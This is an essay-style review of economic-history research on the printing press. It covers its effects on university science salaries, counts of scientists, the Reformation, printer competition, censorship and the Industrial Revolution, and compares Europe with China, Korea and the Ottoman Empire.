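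### Was it the press?

In his earlier work, Dittmar could compare cities that had a press with cities that didn't. He can't do that for universities, because printers reached almost all the university cities within a few years. Presses opened in Rome in 1467, in Florence and Bologna in 1471, and in Padua in 1472. The study therefore compares the years before printing with the years after, and scientific subjects with other subjects. Anything else that made science more valuable from the 1470s onwards would look like an effect of printing.

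Dittmar deals well with several alternative explanations. Science professors' pay had risen before Columbus sailed in 1492, and long before Luther's protest of 1517. Constantinople fell to the Ottomans in 1453, but most of the Greek scholars who moved to Italy were not scientists, and many had come earlier. Humanism, the movement to recover and teach the classics, had been growing more fashionable in Italian universities. Before printing, pay rose faster for professors of humanist subjects than for their colleagues, but afterwards it did not. If the trends of the early 1400s had continued, pay would have risen more for professors of poetry than for professors of astronomy.

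War is harder to rule out as an explanation. French armies invaded Italy in 1494, beginning decades of fighting. Rulers needed people who could calculate the path of a cannonball and design walls to withstand it, and the economic historian Paul David has suggested that this raised the demand for mathematics. In the arts faculties, which taught mathematics and astronomy, scientific and non-scientific professors earned similar salaries until the early 1500s. By the 1540s the science professors earned nearly four times as much as a craftsman, and their non-scientific colleagues nearly twice as much. The science premium that appeared before 1500 therefore seems to have come mostly from medicine. Mathematicians and astronomers, whose work Eisenstein had most in mind, got their raise a generation after the first presses, while the war was going on.

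Average pay in medicine may also have started rising between 1450 and 1474, though most Italian cities had no press for most of that period. In Siena, schoolteachers' pay rose from about the same as a craftsman's in the third quarter of the fifteenth century to nearly twice as much in the early sixteenth, while bank clerks had no comparable gain. Demand for teachers of every kind, not only those in science, may have been growing, whether because of cheap books or for some other reason.

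The salary records are uneven. Florence's university moved to Pisa, so the data include Florence salaries only from before printing and Pisa salaries only from after the move. Padua, where Galileo taught, has usable salary records for just seven years. The draft's exact figures are also provisional, since it is labeled "Version 0.1 – Preliminary", gives the number of salaries as 8,357 in one place and 7,775 in another, and does not seem to have a published successor.

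Even so, payrolls have a great advantage over most historical evidence about science, because university treasurers recorded what professors earned whether or not anyone would remember those professors later.

### Was there a Scientific Revolution?

Salaries show how much employers valued science. To measure how much scientists discovered, researchers have to count discoveries or discoverers instead, which brings them into an old dispute over whether science changed suddenly.

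The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the 1910s that science developed gradually and that its later achievements rested on medieval work. The sociologist Toby Huff places the foundations of science in the 1200s, when Europeans created universities and gave them legal independence. Steven Shapin began his 1996 book *The Scientific Revolution* by denying that there had been one. Most historians, however, think something changed profoundly between the 1400s and the 1600s, though they choose different moments. The economic historian DeLong's *On the Birth of Science as We Know It* dates the change from the books of 1543 to Newton's *Principia* in 1687. He treats printing as one of several causes that reinforced each other, along with rivalry among elites, skilled instrument makers, a religious climate that often favoured the study of nature, and academies. In his account, earlier bursts of discovery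 had stalled, while Europe's continued because the combination made it easier to check whether a claim was true.

If science has grown at a constant rate since the Middle Ages, printing can't have sped it up much, however useful the press was to Galileo.

Dittmar finds that the numbers of scientists and of major inventions and discoveries were low and flat before 1450 and grew steadily afterward. He took the scientists from an 1863 biographical dictionary and the inventions and discoveries from a 1908 handbook, which lists 1,323 made between 1200 and 1650.

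De Courson and colleagues find no break in the trend of scientific production. They collected the Wikipedia biographies of 22,943 scientists, writers, philosophers, artists and musicians, including 6,620 scientists. In each of the English, French and German editions, they scored each scientist by the length of the page, the number of languages that had one, and the number of other pages linking to it, then merged the nine scores into one. A country's scientific production in a given year is the total score of its scientists who turned 35 within 25 years of that date, and dividing by population gives production per head.

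European scientific production grew at a steady pace between 1300 and 1850, apart from a slump between about 1690 and 1730. It grew no faster in the seventeenth century than before or after. De Courson and colleagues conclude that the Scientific Revolution came more from accumulation than from acceleration, and that by the seventeenth century enough knowledge had built up for scholars to notice that they knew more than anyone before them. Production was already rising around 1450, and its growth rate changed little as printing spread.

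Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies draw their charts. Suppose the number of active scientists had grown by 1 per cent a year from 1300 and reached 300 in 1650. There would have been about 9 in 1300 and 41 in 1450. Dittmar uses an ordinary scale, on which this growth would stay close to the bottom of the chart for 150 years and then climb. De Courson and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, on which it would be a straight line. Steady growth would not produce the completely flat start that Dittmar describes, but with so few scientists alive before 1450, it is hard to tell steady growth from none.

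The studies also count different people. De Courson and colleagues exclude physicians because, in their view, physicians added little to medical knowledge before the late nineteenth century. Medicine is a large part of what Dittmar counts as science. If printing's early effect was on medical teaching, as the salaries suggest, the Wikipedia study would have missed it.

### What the curve can and cannot show

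De Courson and colleagues judge the effect of printing from the shape of the curve. They ran regressions on income, urbanisation, universities, parliaments and religion, but none on printing. They also point out that printing did not transform science in Tang China or the seventeenth-century Ottoman Empire, and that ancient Greek science did well without it. The Ottoman example is weak, since hardly anyone there printed in Arabic script before the 1720s.

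The index would also blur a sudden change. If the number of new scientists had doubled overnight in 1450, the index would have climbed gradually from 1425 to 1475. Copernicus turned 35 in 1508, so he counts only toward the totals for 1483 to 1533, even though his book came out in 1543.

A few scientists can also change the total substantially. The scores follow a power law in which the most important scientist counts roughly twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. If thirty scientists fall within a fifty-year period, the top one supplies about a quarter of the total. Adding or removing one astronomer could therefore hide a sizeable effect of printing in the fifteenth century. A lasting rise in the growth rate would be easier to detect, because it would eventually make the line steeper across several centuries.

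In this study, national prosperity is more closely linked to scientific output than printing is. The Dutch led Europe in science per head in the seventeenth century and the English in the eighteenth, when each was rich and growing. Countries with higher income per person produced more science per head, after allowing for the date. Active parliaments and Protestant majorities were at least as closely linked to science as income was. The article's text also reports a strong link with urbanisation, but in its table that link is not statistically significant for scientists. De Courson and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that good institutions could have produced both the wealth and the science. Their population figures come from the 1978 atlas that Guinnane criticises, so the per-head comparisons depend on its guesses.

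They fitted eleven models of how a country's science developed, and the best predictors were its own recent production and its income. Adding the production of other countries, weighted by how near their capitals were, did not improve the prediction. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that printing helped science by carrying ideas across borders. A book printed in Venice or Basel could reach readers in most of Western Europe, and knowledge that every country shares can't explain why some did better than others. The model can detect influence that fades with distance, but the more freely books travelled, the less of that there would have been.

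### Who gets remembered

Printing changed who left a record, which biases all of these counts. *How the medium shapes the message* (2015) uses two large collections of biographies and an instrumental variable to compare cities that adopted printing early with others. The early adopters produced a larger number of famous scientists and artists, but not of famous political leaders. The paper attributes this to printing, which helped scientists and artists spread their work and build on each other's ideas.

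The same pattern would appear if printing had only preserved names. Chronicles recorded kings with or without a press, but whether a mathematician in a provincial town was remembered depended much more on a surviving book. The finding about leaders shows that early printing cities do not simply have better records of everyone, but they could still have better records of scholars.

*Flaminio Rota* describes a sixteenth-century anatomist who became famous without publishing. Most of the professors on the payrolls Dittmar studied did not publish either, and a count based on biographies will probably miss many of them.

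Knowledge about scientists was better preserved after 1450, which should make science appear to accelerate even if it didn't. This weakens the evidence from Dittmar's count of scientists, which shows a break at that point. Dittmar acknowledges this, and adds that preserving knowledge about science may have been an important effect of printing in its own right. The same bias seems to strengthen the case made by de Courson and colleagues, whose curve shows no acceleration despite it.

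But records were improving before 1450 too. If today's sources cover the scientists of 1300 only half as well as those of 1450, the measured growth rate from 1300 to 1450 is too high by about 0.46 percentage points a year. If coverage then stopped improving after printing spread, true growth could have risen by 0.46 points while measured growth stayed the same. Over the four centuries to 1850, that increase would make science about six times larger than it would otherwise have been. Nobody knows how complete the records of 1300 are, so the straight line through 1450 is not strong evidence against a break there.

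### Before Gutenberg and after 1800

The economist Eric Chaney has used surviving manuscripts to measure medieval science before printing. By Dittmar's account, he finds that European scientific activity rose as universities spread, overtook that of the Islamic world in the 1100s and 1200s, and then stayed roughly level from the mid-1300s to the mid-1400s. This plateau is consistent with the flat salaries before 1475 but not with steady growth in total scientific production since 1300. But the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population at the start of the plateau, so if the amount of scientific writing stayed level, the amount per person rose.

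Science declined in the medieval Islamic world without any change in how people copied books. *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney, 2016) measures what share of the books written there were about science, using Harvard's library collection and a catalogue of books from seventeenth-century Istanbul. The share fell during the medieval period, and Chaney thinks the most likely cause was the growing political power of religious leaders. Books that reach an American university library are not a random sample, but the Istanbul catalogue partly guards against that problem. If institutions could stop science in a society that had been leading the world, cheaper books were probably not enough to start it.

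After the sixteenth century, books are a less useful measure, because scientists increasingly published in journals. The first two journals appeared in Paris and London in 1665. Shuttleworth and Charnley (2016), in *Science periodicals in the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries*, put the number of science periodicals worldwide at about 100 around 1800 and an estimated 10,000 by 1900. The number therefore grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1665 to 1800 and by 4.7 per cent a year in the nineteenth century. This acceleration is more striking because a series that starts from two titles can easily grow fast at first.

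Counts of periodicals include popular magazines as well as learned journals, and they do not measure the number of discoveries. Until the early nineteenth century, scientists considered a letter or a lecture an equally good way to announce a result, so the counts understate how much they communicated before then. Part of the growth in periodicals therefore reflects a change in how scientists reported their work. Still, the boom came about 350 years after Gutenberg, when steam presses and machine-made paper were making print much cheaper and far more people were working as scientists.

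### What a careful reader may conclude

The strongest evidence that printing affected science at all is the rise in university salaries. Within about a generation of the first presses, Italian universities were paying much more for scientific teaching and offering more of it. Printing is a good explanation for the timing, though not the only one for the mathematicians. Higher pay would have drawn talented people into science, and their extra research should have produced more ideas, though none of the studies shows that step directly.

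The evidence gives less support to the idea that printing kept making science grow faster. Records from before 1450 are too thin to show whether the growth rate jumped when printing arrived, but later records are much better. If the benefits had built up as books became cheaper and more people learned to read, science should have grown faster in the seventeenth century than in the sixteenth. The only study that measures both centuries found no such increase.

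Eisenstein's cases show convincingly that particular scientists used printed books in ways that would have been difficult with manuscripts, but they can't show how many discoveries would have come later, or not at all, without the press. Other influences also shaped what scientists did with their books. *On the shoulders of science* (Koschnick, 2023) traces changes in seventeenth-century English science to the teachers at Oxford and Cambridge. By then, England had had printing for well over a century.

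## Why did printing change some places more than others?

Chinese printers carved whole pages into wood from the seventh century, and Korean printers were casting metal type by the thirteenth. Both countries reached modern rates of economic growth long after Europe did. If printing alone sped up progress, the earliest users should have gained the most. In the Ottoman Empire, which traded constantly with Venice, a center of printing, hardly anyone printed in Arabic script before the 1720s. Comparing China and Korea with Europe, and European towns with one another, helps show what else a society needed.

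### China's wooden blocks

Chinese printers knew about movable type, which an artisan named Bi Sheng made from baked clay in the eleventh century, but most kept printing from carved wooden blocks. Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, treats this as a rational business decision and examines how far the Chinese script explains it. Gutenberg could print a Bible with fewer than 300 different characters, while a Chinese printer needed thousands, with many copies of the common ones. The imperial court's workshop made about 250,000 pieces of bronze type to print an encyclopedia in the 1720s.

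Suppose carving the blocks for a book costs 100 days' wages and setting it in type costs 40. Type saves 60 days' wages per book, but the printer has to buy the type first. If a European set costs 1,500 days' wages, he recovers the money after 25 books. If a Chinese set costs ten times as much, he needs 250 books.

Blocks are also better for reprinting, because the carving is already done, whereas a printer who has reused his type must set the book again. In the example, three printings from type took 120 days of typesetting alone, so blocks would be cheaper even if the type were free. According to a UCLA course text on book history, blocks suit texts that stay the same and sell steadily, and Tibetan monks still print prayers from them. A printer with blocks can also make fifty copies, sell them and then make fifty more, which would have protected the Italian printers who produced too many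 classical texts in 1472.

Lin (2013) warns against treating woodblock printing and movable type as one technology, because their economics were very different. Woodblocks made it cheap to reprint an old book, while movable type also made it cheap to publish a new one. If progress depends more on new books than on extra copies of old ones, Chinese printing, which relied mostly on woodblocks, was the less powerful tool. Europe did produce far more books, according to Angeles, though the difference in scripts is only one possible reason.

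Stasavage examines whether printing in China, which began with Buddhist texts and was closely tied to monasteries, opened up the imperial civil service examination. He counts the men who gained the highest degree although nobody in their extended family had held it in the previous five generations. If printing did help such men, it widened access to learning while directing much of the new talent into government.

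China is good evidence that printing did not make sustained growth inevitable, but it doesn't show that printing had no effect. Printing spread widely under the Song dynasty (960–1279), one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history. Trade and cities also grew then, so it is hard to tell how much printing contributed to that inventiveness.

### Korea's metal type

Korea's history suggests that the technology alone was not enough. Hippe (2015) notes that Korea had movable metal type centuries before Gutenberg and also had an alphabet, so the Chinese script can't fully explain why printing changed it less. The oldest surviving book printed with metal type is Korean and dates from 1377.

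The alphabet came later than the type, however. King Sejong's scholars created it in the 1440s, around the time Gutenberg was developing his press, and educated Koreans kept writing mostly in classical Chinese for centuries. The new letters also had to be grouped into square syllables, so a printer who cast each syllable as one piece still needed a large set of type.

The larger difference was who did the printing. From 1403 the Korean court cast its own type, which it used mainly to print small editions for officials and schools. The court had little reason to look for new readers or lower its prices, whereas Europe's commercial printers had to sell what they printed.

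The Korean case therefore shows that metal type alone is not enough to transform a society. It is weaker evidence about the effects of cheap, plentiful books, because Korea's printers never produced them.

### Why the Ottomans waited

The Ottomans adopted cannon and muskets quickly but waited almost three centuries to permit printing in Turkish, which they wrote in Arabic script. They had access to the printing press, since Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by 1493. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the difference by what the sultan stood to lose from each technology.

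One explanation for Ottoman resistance to printing is that it threatened the sultan's tax income. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if his subjects believe he has a right to rule. Ottoman religious scholars gave the sultan this legitimacy, and their own authority depended on controlling how people learned religious texts. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars and therefore reduced the sultan's income. Guns, which the Ottomans adopted, posed no such threat. In Western Europe, the alliance between kings and the Church had broken down before 1450, so kings had little reason to stop printers, and the Church could not stop them alone. On this view, the Ottomans dropped their resistance in the eighteenth century because the sultan by then had other sources of legitimacy.

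The theory explains why the same government welcomed one invention and held back another, but the evidence that the Ottomans banned printing is disputed. Historians usually cite decrees of 1485 and 1515. Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) argues that the claim of a ban rests largely on European writers rather than Ottoman documents. Readers may instead not have wanted printed books. Ibrahim Müteferrika, who opened the first Turkish press with official permission in 1727, published only seventeen works before he died in the 1740s, and the press then stood mostly idle for decades.

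Müteferrika's slow sales may not reflect weak demand for printed books in general, because his permission excluded religious books, which students and scholars bought most. The sultan could have allowed printing and still protected the clergy through this restriction, which would have kept the market small.

The Ottoman case shows that access to a technology doesn't guarantee its use. It can't show what printing does to a society, because so little printing took place. It also can't show how much the delay held back Ottoman science and income, because both might have developed in much the same way with more presses.

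### What happened when a printer died

Within Europe, most printers were private businesses, but in the sixteenth century about 40 per cent of printing cities had only one firm, and another 20 per cent had two. Cartels formed even in large centres. In 1480 the two biggest printers in Venice, who had produced a third of the city's editions in the previous decade, formed a syndicate. Both printers died within a year, and the syndicate collapsed.

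*New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017) uses deaths like these to study competition, extending the natural experiment that Dittmar began in 2013. A death weakened the printer's firm and ended any agreements he had with rivals, which let others enter the trade. The firm then produced less, but the city as a whole produced more. Over the following ten years, a death left a city with about one more firm than it would otherwise have had.

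One study uses data on about 299,000 editions printed between 1454 and 1600, including business manuals from a catalogue of 1,151. It identifies printers' deaths partly from books that name a widow or heirs as the publisher. Those books only show deaths that a firm survived, so for German-speaking cities the study also uses a biographical dictionary of printers.

The table compares their ordinary estimates with those that use only the changes caused by deaths.

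| Effect | Ordinary estimate | Estimate from printers' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One more firm: extra editions per year | 2.9 | 3.6 to 6.9 |
| One more firm that printed business manuals: extra manuals per year | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.11 |
| One more firm before 1517: chance of a German city printing at least 25 Protestant works, 1518–54 | +8 points | +14 points |
| The same, for at least 25 Catholic works | +1 point | +24 points |
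| The same, for at least 50 Protestant works | +8 points | +18 points |
| The same, for at least 50 Catholic works | +4 points | +5 points |
| One more business manual: extra city growth, 1500–1600 | 0.7% | 0.7% to 2.5% |

The results for total output and for manuals are the most convincing, because they compare a city's output with its own a few years earlier. The effect on religious printing is less clear. Dittmar and Seabold emphasise that competition helped Protestant ideas more than Catholic ones. This is plausible because a city's only printer usually depended on contracts from the council, which at first opposed Luther, while a rival without such contracts had less to lose. But some printers worked for both sides, such as Johan Knappe of Erfurt, who published Luther's works and the papal decree condemning him. The estimates from deaths also show a large Catholic effect at the lower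 threshold, and Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they can't consistently rule out equal effects for Protestant and Catholic ideas.

City growth is the hardest outcome to attribute to competition. Once business manuals are taken into account, the total number of books a city printed has almost no relation to its growth. If all 1,151 manuals had come from the 239 cities in the sample, each city would have published about five on average. At 0.7 to 2.5 per cent per manual, that would mean 3 to 12 per cent extra growth over a century in which the average city grew by 30 per cent. In a version that measures manuals in logarithms, going from no manuals to one adds roughly 8 to 15 per cent to a city's size, which is a large effect for a single edition.

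A growing city might have attracted more publishers of manuals, and so recorded more of their deaths. Dittmar and Seabold reduce this problem by comparing cities whose printing trades were similar before 1500. They also find that the deaths of printers who didn't publish manuals had little effect on growth.

To check the timing, they counted people from 65 German-speaking cities who later earned an entry in the national biographical dictionary. When a manual printer died, the generation then about 20 years old produced 0.74 more notable people outside the Church and nobility per city per decade, against an average of 0.40. People who were already 30 showed no such gain. The estimates for people born in the decade of a death, or twenty years after one, are larger but too imprecise to interpret. The pattern fits the idea that young people learned from manuals, though it rests on a few dozen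 famous careers.

These figures come from a preliminary draft. The abstract of Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, reports the same main findings.

Competition between printers may have been less local. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), the high cost of starting an edition encouraged printers to specialise in different books and trade them widely, rather than compete directly in one city. If so, readers could get a manual from elsewhere, and a city's own output is a poor measure of what its merchants knew. Each account may hold for different kinds of books, since pamphlets were urgent and cheap to reprint, while a large Latin folio could be sold at the next fair.

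### Towns that already had clocks

Besides unmet demand, printers needed the skills to cast metal accurately and keep a complicated machine working, which was easier where craftsmen already did similar work. In *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021) use a public mechanical clock as a sign that a town had such craftsmen. Clockmakers were often locksmiths or goldsmiths, and Gutenberg had trained as a metalworker. Of the 764 towns in the study, 30 per cent had a clock by 1450 and 22 per cent had a press by 1500.

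Rich towns could afford both clocks and presses, so Boerner and colleagues use solar eclipses as an instrumental variable for clocks. Between 800 and 1283, some parts of Europe saw two or more eclipses within a century. They argue that these regions took more interest in astronomy and built more astronomical instruments, from which the first mechanical clocks developed. Repeated eclipses made a town 13 percentage points more likely to have a clock and 5 points more likely to have a press. Dividing 5 by 13 implies that having a clock made a town 38 points more likely to have a press, and their full estimates range from 34 to 45 points.

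The size of the effect is striking because clocks were cheap. Duisburg paid 10 gulden for its first one and 60 to renovate a church tower roof at about the same time. It's hard to believe that the clock alone created a pool of skilled workers. Using eclipses as an instrument for clocks assumes that eclipses affected printing only through clocks, but a town interested in astronomy could have attracted scholars and instrument makers whether or not it bought a clock.

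A clock may be a useful sign that a city had the skills printing required. Printing spread fastest to places that already had some of what it needed, so part of the later advantage of printing cities may have come from their craftsmen rather than the press. The usual controls for city size, rivers and universities would not account for this.

### Universities, rival rulers and censors

Universities gave printers authors, proofreaders and a steady market for Latin books. Early printers went to university towns, commercial centres and monasteries, and Basel's presses produced mainly scholarly books before the Reformation. Professors' pay rose after printing arrived, particularly in science. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, find that the Reformation led graduates of Protestant universities to move away from theology towards secular work, especially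 government administration.

No single ruler could suppress a book throughout Europe, and printers could move. About 8 per cent of those in Dittmar and Seabold's data moved permanently to another city. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, a publisher in Leiden, in the Protestant Netherlands, brought out his last major book. Getting around a ban in this way was much harder for a Korean scholar whose court owned the type.

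Fragmentation didn't protect everyone from censorship. The papacy issued its first general list of forbidden books in 1559, and it could enforce the list best in Italy, where printing had spread to more cities than in any other country. Blasutto and de la Croix, in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), follow members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. At first the censored authors had stronger publication records than the rest, but the gap narrowed over time. Blasutto and de la Croix interpret this as talented people moving to safer subjects.

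Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that censorship substantially reduced what Italian scholars published. Some of the loss came from books that readers could no longer get, and some from authors who chose other work. An index of banned titles misses the second effect because it can't include books that nobody dared to write. Blasutto and de la Croix separate the two effects with a mathematical model of how scholars choose subjects and learn from each other, so the size of the estimated loss depends on that model. Italy also suffered a severe plague in 1630 and lost trade to the Atlantic ports.

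Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, study the forbidden books, along with their authors, printers and places of publication. They find that censorship reduced the printing of banned authors, as the Church intended, but also harmed the spread of knowledge and city growth. This complements the Italian study, which looked at professors rather than printers and cities. However, censors tended to act where printers were producing books the Church objected to, so the comparison has to separate the effect of censorship from whatever made those cities unusual.

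If these estimates are roughly right, the effect of a press depended on who governed the city. A city could keep its press and still lose much of the benefit. This makes the average effect of printing hard to interpret, because it combines cities where printers were fairly free with cities where they weren't.

### The Reformation and its wars

The censors were reacting to the Reformation, which the press had helped to spread. Between 1517 and 1520 Luther wrote 30 treatises, which sold more than 300,000 copies. Preachers carried his message from town to town, and people read pamphlets aloud to those who couldn't read.

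Boerner and colleagues report that Jared Rubin's 2014 study found cities with a press by 1500 were 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Their own estimates are 33 points for 1530, 42 for 1560 and 36 for 1600. If 22 per cent of towns had a press, and the press made each of them 29 to 36 points more likely to turn Protestant, then printing accounts for 6 to 8 points of the 32 per cent of towns that were Protestant in 1600, or a fifth to a quarter of the total. Pamphlets also travelled to towns without presses, which would make printing's true contribution larger.

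These estimates use distance from Mainz as an instrument, which has the same weaknesses here as in studies of growth. Mainz lay in the middle of the Holy Roman Empire, where hundreds of lords and self-governing cities could choose their own religious policy. Towns farther away more often belonged to strong kingdoms whose rulers decided for them. Boerner and colleagues control for country and for distance from Wittenberg and Zurich, the two early centres of reform. Neighbouring towns still made similar choices after these controls. A test for such clustering gives values of 3.7 for 1560 and 2.4 for 1600, above the usual warning level of 2, though Boerner and colleagues caution that the test isn't strictly comparable for this kind of model.

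Dittmar and Seabold provide more direct evidence because they measured what presses printed. They classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic from the wording of their titles, a method that identified an author's side correctly 86 per cent of the time. German cities that printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were more likely to pass a law establishing the Reformation before 1555. A typical difference in output between cities was associated with a difference of 6 to 9 percentage points in the likelihood of passing such a law.

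Some consequences of the Reformation probably helped people learn. Reformation laws set up public schools in many cities. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, in *Language, Knowledge and Growth*, find that printers switched quickly from Latin to everyday languages after 1517, and that the share of titles in those languages rose from about 30 per cent in 1500 to almost 60 per cent in 1600. More people could then read what the presses produced, and the range of authors and subjects widened. In the seven decades before Luther, cheaper books alone had not produced these changes.

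More than a century of religious wars followed the Reformation, and the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed millions of people in central Europe. Magdeburg was one of the first cities to receive printed copies of Luther's theses, and it later became a centre of Protestant publishing. In 1631 an imperial army stormed and burned it, killing around 20,000 people. A count the next year found fewer than 500 inhabitants.

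Printing didn't cause these wars on its own, since princes also fought over territory, taxes and succession. But if presses made the Reformation much more successful, some of the deaths should be counted among printing's effects. Estimates of printing's average effect on city growth reflect only the deaths in the cities sampled, and many of the victims died in villages.

War also moved the gains from printing from one city to another. Antwerp, one of Europe's main centres for printing and commerce, lost about half its people in the years around its surrender to Spain in 1585. Many of its merchants, craftsmen and printers went north to Amsterdam and Leiden, where they helped build the Dutch Republic's later lead in books and science.

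## Did printed knowledge help to start the Industrial Revolution?

England took up printing late. William Caxton opened its first press in 1476, and few English towns had one by 1500. Britain was still the first country to industrialise, in the decades after about 1760, when mill owners began to replace hand tools and animal power with machines driven by water and steam. If printed knowledge helped to cause this, the effect took about three centuries to appear.

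### Dating the start of growth

The length of the delay depends on what counts as growth. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth to about 1600, some 150 years after Gutenberg. They estimated how likely it was that the pace of growth changed in each decade between 1550 and 1800, and the decade of 1600 was clearly the most likely. But they put the chance that growth began before 1640 at only 59 per cent, and before 1680 at 73 per cent. That leaves about one chance in four that it began more than two centuries after Caxton brought printing to England.

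Income per person gives a later date. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, describes how he and his colleagues estimated annual national income from 1270 using manor accounts, inventories of farmers' estates, customs records and the number of book titles in the British Library. Their series jumps after the Black Death, stays flat from about 1400 to 1650 and then starts to rise. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trend lines to this series.

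| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (Bouscasse and colleagues) | before 1600 | 0% |
| | 1600–1800 | about 0.2% |
| | 1810–1860 | about 0.5% |
| Income per person (Crafts and Mills), leaving out the Black Death jump | before 1663 | 0.03% |
| | 1663–1707 | 0.84% |
| | 1707–1822 | 0.27% |
| | after 1822 | 1.03% |

Population growth can reconcile the two measures. In the equation that Bouscasse and colleagues use, productivity growth of 0.2 per cent a year leaves wages flat if the population grows by a little under 0.4 per cent a year, and England's population was growing at least that fast in the early 1600s. After about 1650 the population stagnated and then fell slightly, so productivity gains raised incomes instead. The pause in population growth therefore explains much of the burst between 1663 and 1707, which faded when the population began to grow again.

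Crafts and Mills chose their dates by looking at the series and reading Broadberry's account of it. When they used a more flexible method, the margins of error were so wide that no period's growth differed significantly from any other's. Simon Kuznets, the economist who defined modern growth, judged it by whether income per person and population could rise quickly together. Britain met that standard only in the nineteenth century, more than 350 years after Gutenberg.

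A delay this long makes a large, quick effect of printing on the English economy very unlikely. But the estimate of zero growth before 1600 has a margin of error of about 1 per cent per decade either way, so it does not rule out a one-time gain of 10 per cent from early printing. Mokyr has proposed a slower route from printing to economic growth.

### From cheap knowledge to better machines

Mokyr treats cheap books as one of a series of connected causes. He distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make or do something, which people can have with very little understanding of why it works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but nobody knew why. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy switched from lemons to a kind of lime with much less vitamin C, and sailors on a polar expedition got scurvy again. Techniques that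 are this poorly understood are hard to improve and easy to spoil. Mokyr thinks most inventions before the eighteenth century were like this, which is why each gave a one-time gain and then stalled.

Easier access to knowledge changed that by letting people with one kind of knowledge find the other. Textbooks, alphabetical encyclopedias, journals, public lectures and a better postal service all helped. A craftsman could find out what natural philosophers (the scientists of the time) had learned about heat or pressure, and a philosopher could find out which problems troubled craftsmen.

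The connection usually ran through particular people. James Watt made and repaired instruments for the University of Glasgow, and in 1763 he began repairing its model of a steam engine. He worked out how much steam the engine wasted by heating and cooling its cylinder at every stroke, and he discussed heat with the chemist Joseph Black. His solution, a separate condenser, worked well only if the piston fitted the cylinder closely. The ironmaster John Wilkinson bored Watt's cylinders using the method of his new machine for boring cannon. Steam engines then gave scientists a reason to study heat more carefully, and what they learned improved later engines. In Mokyr's account, this feedback turns a one-time gain into faster continuing growth, because scientific and practical knowledge keep making each other more productive.

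Finally, educated people had to believe that knowledge could improve ordinary life and that making such improvements was worth their time. Francis Bacon made that case in the early 1600s. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr traces how the idea spread between 1500 and 1700 among scholars who wrote to each other across Europe and competed for reputation.

In this account, printing helps at every stage but is never enough by itself. The theory fits the delay between the printing press and the Industrial Revolution too easily, because it would also fit a delay of one century or four. But it makes some predictions that researchers can check. A small group of well-informed people should matter more than general literacy, and should matter most once there are new techniques to adopt. Attitudes to progress should also change before the economy does.

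### Who bought the *Encyclopédie*

Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing their *Encyclopédie* in 1751. It had many volumes, including plates of the tools and machines of different trades, and only well-off people could afford it. *Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) uses the subscription lists to count more than 7,000 subscriptions in 193 French cities, and takes the number of subscribers relative to population as a measure of each city's scientific elite.

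They reason that ordinary skills make workers more productive with the machines they already have, while people who follow science are quicker to notice and adopt new ones, which is more useful when technology is changing fast. Such an elite should therefore make little difference to a city's growth before industrialisation and a large difference afterwards.

In the first version of the study, Squicciarini and Voigtländer reported that subscriptions strongly predicted city growth after 1750 but not before. Literacy did not predict growth. Industrial activity and the height of soldiers, which reflects how well they ate as children, followed the same pattern as city growth. They also combined British patent records with a French survey of firms from 1837 and concluded that local elites raised productivity in the industries where technology was advancing.

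The lack of any link before 1750 makes it unlikely that these cities had always been more dynamic, but they may have had another advantage that began to help them later, such as bankers or foreign trading partners. The study also does not isolate the effect of print. The average city had about 36 subscriptions, which Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat as a sign of what kind of people lived there. The same lawyers and manufacturers might have adopted British machines just as quickly if the *Encyclopédie* had never appeared.

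Rosenberger's doctoral thesis at the University of Munich comes closest to testing the effect of the books themselves. He used sales of the *Encyclopédie* and of the *Descriptions des Arts et Métiers*, the French Academy of Sciences' account of industrial techniques. Some towns had a bookseller who could buy from the publisher at wholesale prices, so they received more copies for reasons unrelated to their readers. By comparing towns on this basis, he found that the encyclopedias increased city growth.

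This approach addresses the main weakness of the subscription lists, which reflect both the supply of books and the demand for them. It works only if well-connected booksellers were not more likely to be in towns with good commercial prospects, and publishers may well have preferred to deal with such towns. Even so, the result is the best evidence that technical books helped industry and did not just show where educated people lived.

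### Clubs, teachers and instrument makers

In Germany, educated people also exchanged useful knowledge in economic societies, which spread from the late eighteenth century. Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick (2025), in *Flow of Ideas*, located all 3,300 members of the active societies and compared their locations with those of patent holders and World's Fair exhibitors. Regions with more members were more innovative in the late nineteenth century, about a hundred years later.

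Cinnirella and colleagues argue that the societies made useful knowledge easier to access by adopting, producing and spreading new ideas. A landowner who attended meetings could hear which new crop had failed on a neighbour's farm and ask him why, so the study can't separate the effects of print, conversation and the kind of person who joined. Cinnirella and colleagues attribute the lasting effect partly to innovators clustering together. If so, some of the advantage may have come from losses in the regions the innovators left.

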